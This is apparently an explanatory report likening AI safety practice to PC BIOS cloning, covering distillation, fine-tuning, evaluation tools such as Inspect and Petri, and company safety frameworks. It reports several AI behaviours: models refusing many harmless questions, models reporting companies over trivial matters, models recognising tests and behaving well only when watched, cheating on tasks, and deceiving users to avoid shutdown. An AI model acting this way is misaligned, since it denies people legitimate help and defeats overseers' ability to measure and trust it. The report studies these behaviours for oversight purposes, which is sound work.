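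Distillation does not always make a model less safe in every respect. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52 percent for the ordinary models, which made them much less useful without obviously making them safer. But they protected private information better, revealing it in 49.7 percent of cases after seeing examples that encouraged leaks, compared with 96.53 percent for the ordinary models.

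A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which a student acquired its teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to them. The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, so it is probably more dangerous when a company distils its own models than when it copies a rival's.

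Developers can transfer safe behaviour if they try to. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher model refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The researchers passed its safety features on to student models built on four different models, without making the students refuse harmless requests. *DART* (2026) trained a student to judge when demographic groups should receive different treatment. The student first learned the teacher's reasoning but not its unstated limits on harmful answers. After a separate repair stage, the finished model was less toxic than the original, and its accuracy had risen from 39 to 69 percent.

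But making a model safer may weaken its other abilities. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a distilled DeepSeek model gained 25.3 percent in safety but became noticeably worse at reasoning when researchers trained it on answers from a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. A company that copies a rival to gain abilities may not accept that loss.

A published model comes with whatever refusals it was trained to make, but these are easily lost when users fine-tune it, as many do, by training it further for a particular job. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that fine-tuning can remove safety training even if the new data contains nothing harmful, and that most well-meaning developers probably do not know this. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found more damage when the new data resembled the data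 used in the original safety training. To avoid that resemblance, a developer would need to know what the original data was, and companies seldom publish it.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a supply-chain risk in which organisations may download a fine-tuned model and use it without repeating the safety training. The paper audited 14 public models, nine derived from Llama-3.2-1B and five from Qwen3-1.7B. The sample deliberately included some models that were unsafe by design, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. PC manufacturers made a similar mistake with PKfail, when they left the supplier's test keys in finished computers.

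A clone's BIOS had to return IBM's error codes because existing programs checked for them. Few applications depend on a model's refusals this way, so a developer copying the model doesn't have to reproduce them to keep its customers.

### The missing right answer

A BIOS routine that reads a disk sector either returns the correct 512 bytes or it does not. There is no single correct response when someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. A worried parent should get an answer and a poisoner should not, but there is usually no way to tell which of them is asking, so two careful developers might reasonably train their models to respond differently.

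The result of a safety test therefore depends on what the tester counts. In the medical experiment, the teacher failed to refuse 14 percent of harmful prompts, against 78 percent for the unmodified Llama, so it was much safer by that measure. But when the classifier judged the content of the answers, the teacher was more dangerous, with 66 percent of its answers unsafe against 46 percent of Llama's. At least half of the teacher's answers must have counted both as refusals and as unsafe.

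Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Because people cannot read every answer, many testers use a guard, an AI model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines whether such labels can be trusted after harmless fine-tuning in several languages. It checks one guard against human labels, three other automated judges, and readers who did not know which model had produced each answer. Testing a PC clone with Lotus 1-2-3 required no such check, because anyone could see a blank screen.

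Testers can still identify very unsafe models. If one model explains how to culture a dangerous virus and another refuses however the tester phrases the question, the second is almost certainly safer. It is harder to tell whether a copy is as safe as the original. With a BIOS, engineers could compare the copy and the original by running the same programs on both.

### Rules that anyone may copy

A behaviour specification is a developer's written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced in February 2025 that its specification was in the public domain under CC0, a licence that lets anyone use the text for any purpose without asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, has the same licence. That September, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft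 unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It is less clear whether other companies may reuse Microsoft's text.

IBM sued companies that copied its BIOS because clones took its customers. An AI developer, however, has a selfish reason to want rivals to copy its safety practices. If it spends an extra two weeks testing each model before release, it falls two weeks behind any rival that does not, and it catches up if the rival adopts the same practice. It may also want regulators and the public to think well of it, and publishing a document about its practices is an easy way to achieve that.

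Despite these licences, no leading developer seems to have adopted a rival's specification as its own. Microsoft could legally have started from either OpenAI's text or Anthropic's, but it wrote its own draft. It may have borrowed ideas from them, which would be hard to detect because CC0 does not require credit.

Parts of these documents would also make little sense at another company. One of the three goals in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and a competitor would probably want its product to have a character of its own.

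In the cleanroom, a programmer could write a working BIOS from the specification and the chipmakers' data sheets. But a company that copied every word of Claude's constitution would get a model that behaves differently, because its training data and methods would be different. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company uses the constitution throughout training, but that Claude may not always live up to it.

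The specifications may be more useful to outsiders than to rivals. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. An outsider can test an OpenAI model against OpenAI's own rules, and has a stronger complaint if the model breaks them. But the results would not be comparable between companies, because each company's models would be tested against different rules.

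### Procedures and secret evidence

A company's safety procedures are harder for outsiders to examine than its models. Suppose a developer promises three weeks of tests for hacking ability but spends only three days on them. Customers receive the same model either way, and they would learn about the shortened testing only if the company admitted it, an employee talked or something went wrong.

Developers do give some outside evaluators access to internal data. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR such access so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024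 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Data on how much AI speeds up a developer's research is safety evidence because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems before the next model arrives. But a competitor could use the same data to learn which methods work and where to spend its computing power. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to state whether they depended on removed material.

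Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public text put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private text gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public sentence was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it omitted the uncertainty.

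The uncertainty mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for faster research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, has also tried to see the evidence. He asked Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish operations, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She declined to provide the unredacted report, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter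 with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy might let the committee check METR's conclusions, but other developers still could not see in detail how the assessment worked and repeat it on themselves.

IBM could print its BIOS in a manual because copyright still protected the code after everyone had read it. Copyright does not protect a method of training a model, and a patent would require the company to publish the method. Secrecy is the main protection left, and it hides safety evidence along with commercial secrets. A company can still publish some safety evidence, such as how often its model refused a set of harmful requests, without revealing much about how it trained the model.

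### Four predictions

The PC is a single case, and the differences from AI are large. It still suggests four things that should happen to AI safety practices if the same forces are at work:

1. Interfaces and testing tools will converge without anyone requiring it. A developer that adopts a common tool saves the cost of writing its own and can use tests that others have written. The pull should be weaker for testing tools than for MCP, because customers do not need their AI supplier to use any particular one. The prediction fails if most frontier developers keep incompatible private tools even though good free ones exist.

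2. Safety documents will converge in form more than in content. A company can copy a rival's headings and vocabulary for almost nothing, but a promise to delay a profitable model could be very expensive. If several companies voluntarily adopted the same thresholds and the same required safeguards, and kept to them, this prediction would be wrong.

3. Developers will be strictest about whatever outsiders can test. Clone makers matched IBM's display memory exactly because anyone with a copy of Lotus could check it, and dropped parity when few customers noticed. Refusals that any user can try to get around should therefore improve faster than internal procedures that only employees see. Strict internal procedures at companies that nobody inspects would count against this.

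4. Shared tools will spread shared faults, as AMI's test keys did. Suppose six developers each write their own scoring program, and each program has a 10 percent chance of a serious error. The chance that all six are wrong is one in a million if the errors are independent. If they share one program with the same 10 percent chance, all six are wrong 10 percent of the time. More people would be checking the shared program, so its chance of error might be lower, but it would have to be very much lower to make a simultaneous failure as unlikely as it was with six.

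## Shared software for testing AI models

In the 1980s a clone maker could license a finished BIOS from Phoenix instead of writing one. People who test AI models have had a similar option since May 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released its evaluation framework, Inspect, as open-source software that anyone may read, use and change for free. Husain (2025) reports in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that JJ Allaire developed it during a sabbatical at the institute. Allaire had earlier founded RStudio, a company that makes tools for statisticians.

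### One test from start to finish

Without a framework, a tester has to write code that sends questions to the model, runs its commands safely, handles errors and saves the results. Inspect does all this, so the tester supplies only the parts specific to the test. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* gives a tiny example that checks whether a model can find out if a file exists.

| Part | What it is | In this test |
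|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Questions with their expected answers | Is there a file called bar.txt in the current directory? Expected answer: "Yes" |
| Solver | The steps that produce the model's answer | Give the model one tool, then let it respond |
| Tool | An action the model can request | List the files in a directory |
| Sandbox | An isolated place where the tool's commands run | A container that holds bar.txt |
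| Scorer | The rule for marking the answer | Correct if the answer includes "Yes" |
| Log | The record of the run | The messages, the tool request and the score |

Inspect starts the container, which works like a small sealed-off computer, and copies bar.txt into it. It then sends the model the question and a description of the tool. The model cannot run commands itself, so it replies with a request to list the current directory. Inspect runs that command in the container and sends back the result, "bar.txt". The model then answers, perhaps with "Yes, the file is there". The scorer finds "Yes" in the answer and marks it correct.

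The log matters because the mark alone can mislead. A model that guessed "Yes" without looking would get the same mark as one that checked. "There is a file called bar.txt" would fail despite being a good answer, while "Yes or no? I can't tell" would pass. The tester could fix these problems by adding a question about a missing file and having another AI model judge the answers.

In a capture-the-flag test, which measures hacking ability, the model gets a command line in a container and has to find a piece of text hidden there. The container is a sandbox that gives the tester's own computer some protection, but UK AISI warns that a capable model might gain full control of the container. *Inspect*, the manual for UK AISI's testing framework, lists built-in support for more than 20 model providers, so a tester can usually run the same test on a rival's model by changing one name in the command.

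### One model testing another

A fixed list of questions works poorly for behaviour that depends on the situation, such as whether a model would deceive its user to avoid being shut down. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, tests another, the target. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

The tester begins with a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to explore. To test whether the target would report a crime by its employer, for example, the auditor invents a company and gives the target documents to summarise, with evidence of wrongdoing hidden among them. The company has no real email system, so if the target tries to send an email, the auditor makes up the system's response. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The judge then scores the transcript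 from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

In Anthropic's pilot with 14 models and 111 seed instructions, some models tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. A tester writing a fixed list of questions would probably not have thought to include these cases.

The disadvantage is that the auditor improvises, so two runs from the same seed can go differently. The LessWrong post *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes this problem in ordinary Petri audits and reports much more consistent results when the auditor works from a prepared blueprint of the environment.

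Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, used two auditor models, each of which put every target through 181 scenarios. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored each target's 362 transcripts, for a total of 1,086 scores. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A model's average depends on the mix of scenarios. If it deceives its user in half of the scenarios that invite deception, it will average about 0.1 when a fifth of the set invites deception and about 0.2 when two fifths do.

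### The outside evaluators switched

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had run tens of thousands of test questions on its own framework. By early 2025, it had tried Inspect for three months and decided to abandon that framework. The company explains in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that converting its tests for partners who used other software had been painful. It also expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that would take Apollo months to build.

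Apollo also gave reasons to keep its own software. If it switched to Inspect, it would lose control over the design, might wait longer for new features, and could spend weeks converting old tests and finding new bugs. It switched partly because Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours. It also thought the benefits would grow if others adopted Inspect. This is a network effect, but a weaker one than in the PC market, because Apollo could have kept testing models with its own framework.

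METR built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. By June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Inspect had more than 240 contributors, and other government institutions were using it. The Playbook covers the rest of what a testing team needs: places to run untrusted code, a way to track and control requests to model providers, workspaces for researchers, and enough computing power to run the largest downloadable models. Before the Playbook was released, most teams had worked these things out for themselves.

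The ready-made tests come from a companion project, Inspect Evals, which UK AISI launched in November 2024 with the Vector Institute and the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact. It had over 90 tests by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. Its users include METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Few developers say they use them

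These are all outside evaluators. The evidence that frontier developers use the same tools on their own models is much thinner.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among its rivals, only xAI seems to have said publicly that it uses anything similar. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes an alignment audit with an internal tool built on Petri 2.0. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 32 percent of cases when the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) encouraged misuse, up from 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published four months later, has no section on an alignment audit, though the company may have run one without publishing it.

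Inspect Evals includes Google DeepMind's capability tests (UK AISI, *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, 2026), so outsiders can run them, but this doesn't show that DeepMind itself uses Inspect. In 2025, OpenAI took part in an exercise for which Anthropic adapted its auditing agents to compare the two companies' models. A quick search found no statement from OpenAI or Google DeepMind that it uses Inspect or Petri before releasing its own models. They might do so without announcing it, since customers have little interest in which testing software they use. So far, the outside evaluators fit well with the prediction that testing tools would converge without anyone requiring it, but there is little sign of this among the developers.

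A plausible reason for the difference is that Apollo tests many companies' models and has to share its tests with partners, so a common format saves it a lot of work, whereas a frontier developer mostly tests its own models. The developer also has plenty of engineers and software that already fits its internal systems, so it has less to gain from switching than Apollo did and more to lose.

### Why Anthropic gave Petri away

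In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation tools (Mitchell 2026). Anthropic said the move would help Petri's results be "seen as neutral and credible". Allaire, Inspect's creator, is a founder of Meridian, which now also helps develop Inspect.

In Anthropic's first published comparison using Petri, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. There is no sign that Anthropic rigged the test, and it pointed out that Claude's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison. But Anthropic had chosen the scenarios and could have changed them in the next version, so a rival had an obvious reason to doubt that the comparison was fair. IBM's competitors had a similar worry about the Micro Channel, because IBM controlled its future.

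Petri's open code had already removed part of this worry, because a rival could read the scenarios, change any it thought unfair, and keep its own copy if it disliked a later version. xAI had built its tool on Petri a month before the handover, and OpenAI and Google had adopted the Model Context Protocol before Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation. So rivals will evidently use a competitor's tool if it is good and they can control their own copy.

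Petri's handover from Anthropic to Meridian probably matters more for published comparisons than for internal testing. A company can use a rival's software in its own laboratory, but it would be reluctant to let that rival decide how the public ranks its models. Meridian has no model to promote. However, it inherited Anthropic's scenarios and scoring categories, so Petri will be only as neutral as those are until other people revise them.

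### The same software can give different scores

Even if every developer used Inspect, their results might not be comparable, because each tester would still choose the prompt, the tools, how long the model can reason, how many attempts it gets and who marks the answers.

The number of attempts allowed can by itself make a large difference to a model's score. One capture-the-flag example in the Inspect manual allows three attempts. If a model has a 30 percent chance of finding the flag on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³) with three.

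Grading can also differ. When Inspect uses an AI model to grade answers, the model being tested grades its own answers unless the tester chooses another grader. If two developers both kept this default, each model would have a different grader, and the more lenient model might get the higher score.

A model's test score also depends on the software around it. Suppose model A scores 90 percent on a hacking test when its developer adapts the set-up to it. With the standard set-up, A scores 60 percent and model B scores 70 percent. B is ahead when both use the same set-up, but anyone who compared A's 90 percent with B's 70 percent would think B was far behind.

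Both of A's scores are correct. The standard set-up is fairer for ranking models, but the adapted one might better show how dangerous a model is, because a determined criminal would also adapt the software to the model. A safety framework that required stronger safeguards at a score of 80 percent would have to specify which set-up to use.

Developers' own reports combine results from different test set-ups. The Grok 4.6 card uses results from at least seven harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In several comparisons, Grok ran in xAI's harness and each rival ran in its own maker's. This is a reasonable way to compare the products people use, but it makes it hard to tell how much of a difference comes from the model. Effort settings also varied, with Grok 4.6 often running at "high" and most of its rivals at "max".

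Readers often cannot correct for such differences, because the reports omit the settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the sampling settings. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders had provided 16.6 percent of these details and the developers none.

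For 98.2 percent of the pairs of models and tests in the collection, only one party had reported a result, so it was usually impossible to check one party's result against another's. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5 percent about half the time. The collection's coverage depends on what volunteers have added, so the exact percentages may not hold for safety tests. The collection also draws on a repository that converts results from Inspect and other frameworks into one format. If developers published complete logs, a converter like this might make their results comparable even if they never agreed on a framework.

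People can also interpret the same score differently. Grok 4.20 solved 53 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking tests. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because its score "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". This makes sense if attackers can already use an equally capable model. But if every developer reasoned this way, only a model ahead of all the others would count as an added risk, and the industry could reach a dangerous level of capability in small steps.

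### What the institutes agreed

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, completed its first joint guidance on testing AI models, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The guidance is voluntary and intended for outside evaluators.

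Its most useful distinction is between producing answers and marking them. The same grader should mark every model's answers by the same criteria. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out the most each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. By this standard, model A's scores of 90 and 60 percent in the invented hacking test would both be legitimate if each report described the set-up.

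The network also asks evaluators to:

- develop their prompts on one part of the questions and report results only from another part, since otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions;
- check AI graders against human judgements on a sample of answers;
- report the effort setting, the company that hosted the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
- keep complete logs, including those of the AI grader.

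The guidance names Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, as software that makes this easier.

These rules are sensible, and many published results would fail them. But the network left the hardest subjects for later. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a novice. It also excludes propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do, so it does not apply to Petri. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention in the next round. For now, the governments agree most fully about question-and-answer tests, which are probably the least informative about severe risks.

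According to the same post, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their methods as openly as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons. Outsiders would then know how an evaluator ran the test without being able to run it themselves.

### Shared blind spots

Shared tests can also contain shared mistakes, as the PC's firmware did. In *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact's September 2025 funding request, the project's managers reported that users did not fully trust the tests and often did their own checks. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or a model had cheated undetected. Updates to other software could also change how a test worked.

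A silent failure is worse than a crash because the evaluator still gets a score. If a misconfigured tool prevents a model from completing a hacking test, the model looks harmless. In the same request, a UK AISI official said CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the public copy in Inspect Evals. If that copy had such a fault, the British and American governments might both have underestimated the same model, and each would have taken the other's result as confirmation. There is no evidence that this happened.

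The project was also short of staff. It had asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time workers and got money for 1.2. Phoenix had a reason to fix its BIOS because customers paid for it, but most users of Inspect Evals paid nothing. Generality Labs, another London nonprofit, has since taken over the project and now accepts code only from contributors it has already approved. This may reduce new mistakes, but fewer people will be able to fix the old ones directly.

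A more fundamental problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 60 percent of tests. The tester will measure a rate of 4 percent. If the next version recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 1 percent, although the model is no safer. Developers who all used the same recognisable scenarios would all underestimate how often their models misbehave.

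These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested in 9 percent of its audits, and acknowledged that the model might have recognised other tests without saying so. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes cut how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3 percent. They also made some temptations so subtle that a few models apparently overlooked them, which could make a model look better behaved than it is.

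Petri's audits of coding work were still easy to distinguish from real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that an audit could pass for real use 4.6 percent of the time on average, and 32.8 percent when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code to work with. Dish, an add-on to Petri from Meridian and UK AISI, goes further by testing a model inside the actual product. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it works with the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an outsider could give all three the same kind of audit.

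The extra realism has not yet revealed much hidden misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often models cheated on their tasks, and in Petri 2.0 most models misbehaved about as often as before. These results are only mildly reassuring, because even the improved audits were usually recognisable as tests, and a model that behaved well only during tests might still have detected most of them.

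Developers could also train their models on the public scenarios, deliberately or by accident. When a clone maker adjusted its computer until Lotus 1-2-3 ran, its customers benefited directly, because they were going to use Lotus. But Petri's 181 scenarios are only a sample of the situations a model might meet, and a model that has learned them may behave differently elsewhere. An evaluator can keep some scenarios secret so that developers cannot train on them, but then other evaluators cannot run them to check the results.

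## Safety frameworks and safeguards: what developers copied and what they weakened

Safety frameworks are meant to make developers act on test results, which don't make anyone safer on their own. A developer can easily copy the text of a framework (Anthropic's is 21 pages), but keeping the promises in it is harder.

### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and that September Anthropic became the first company to publish one. Anthropic called each set of required protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones. The company left the higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

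Anthropic hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or shape new laws. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) counted this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" (three for OpenAI and eight for DeepMind). Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit, but the idea was METR's, so the other two may have been following METR as much as Anthropic.

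The remaining nine frameworks came after the Seoul summit of May 2024. Their publishers include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, but no Chinese developer.

### What the twelve frameworks share

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | What the company promises | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | To keep users from misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
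| Accountability | Some internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the framework from time to time | 12 |
| Security of model weights | To protect the model from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | To strengthen protection at set levels of ability | 9 |
| Evaluation schedule | To test at particular times or intervals | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | Not to release a model without adequate safeguards | 9 |
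| Conditions for halting development | To stop building a model in some circumstances | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |

The elements that appear in every framework are the easiest to meet, since almost any safeguard, oversight or later revision would satisfy them. Promises that could delay a product or make testing more expensive are less common.

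METR recorded whether each policy included an element, which is little indication of the element's strength. OpenAI and NVIDIA are both among the eight developers with conditions for halting development. OpenAI commits to halting at its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, while NVIDIA mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and doesn't define when that would be. METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially.

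### One threshold at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. They worry that such AI could lead to dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. The table compares DeepMind's and OpenAI's definitions, as METR quotes them, with the newer one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
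|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of the cost | Progress is, or will be, twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A research agent is better than human scientists | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Progress is substantially faster than historical rates |

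Suppose automation has tripled the rate of progress at all three companies. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. OpenAI would not have reached its Critical level by the speed test, though it would surely have passed its lower "High" level, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good engineering assistant. DeepMind might have crossed its threshold, depending on what it means by "substantially". An outsider therefore could not tell which company was further along from reading that one had crossed its threshold and another had not.

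A tripling is within the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, so these differences already matter.

Anthropic's threshold of "double the rate" means two years' usual progress in one year. If more computing power and better methods together normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9), not 18. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

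The companies are closer on biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at helping people with a basic technical education make them. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while DeepMind measures how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI.

xAI's threshold was of a different kind. In the version METR compared, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is easy to check, but it measures the model's refusals, not its knowledge. It is also a fairly loose limit. If a model answers 5 percent of such questions at random, someone who asks 14 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent).

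### The best available framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides evidence against the idea that the frameworks differ because nobody knows what a good one contains. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each of the twelve companies on every criterion.

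Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising when the comparison is with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades.

A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion into what they call a peer ceiling. Suppose there were only two criteria, equally weighted. If company A scores 80 and 0, and company B scores 0 and 60, their averages are 40 and 30, but a framework with the better half of each would score 70.

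For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling (the score a company could reach by adopting the best promises its rivals had already published) was 54 percent, well above Anthropic's score. The median company could therefore have tripled its score without clean-room reverse engineering or new research.

The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The ceiling there was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Other industries have long used audits and risk officers, so ignorance is especially unlikely to explain the gap. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Copying that description is easy, but following it requires a company to appoint the officer and deal with the officer's objections.

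These scores measure what companies have written. A company could score well and ignore its own framework, or protect its models carefully and write little about it. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, and other experts might weight them differently. The choice of criteria and weights affects the exact percentages more than the finding that companies left much of each other's work uncopied.

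### How the promises changed

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Other companies have revised theirs less often, but a framework copied in 2024 may not match the current version of the original.

Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured these revisions in *Silent Revision*. Zhu collected nearly every public version of the twelve frameworks and found that seven companies had published more than one. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, listing each old commitment with its counterpart in the later version, if there was one, and adding commitments that appeared only in the later version. The list had 710 entries.

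A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how strong it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" counted as a weakening, but rewording a promise without changing its force was not material.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230, or 75 percent, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In nine of the twelve revisions, most of the changes were weakenings.

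The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, the share of weakenings would fall to about 48 percent. That would be generous to the companies, because a new promise to publish a report does not replace an old promise to stop training. Still, the frameworks gained roughly as many promises as they lost or loosened. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Without those cases, the 75 percent falls to 70 percent.

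Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own announcement or changelog would have learned of each change. The answer was often "partly", so there are two rates. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate does not. Three real cases show the difference:

| Change | What the company announced | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta no longer rules out releasing a "high"-risk model and may release it with safeguards | Exactly this | Announced | Announced |
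| Microsoft will discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | That it was "adjusting the update cadence" | Silent | Announced |
| OpenAI dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing | Nothing | Silent | Silent |

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some kind of account; the other four were xAI's, which published none. Those eight contained 392 material changes, counting new commitments. Under the strict measure 64 percent of the changes were silent, and under the lenient one 30 percent. For the third that were silent only under the strict measure, a reader would have known roughly where to look but not what had changed.

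The earlier version of DeepMind's safety framework illustrated its threshold for AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 dropped the number, and DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The difference almost disappears by the lenient measure, at 33 and 30 percent. So companies usually mentioned the part they had loosened, but were less likely to say they had loosened it. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write a changelog may be proudest of the new parts.

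Anthropic is the only developer that publishes most revisions of its safety framework with every edit marked. It did not do this for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that version and found 58 of them silent under the strict measure.

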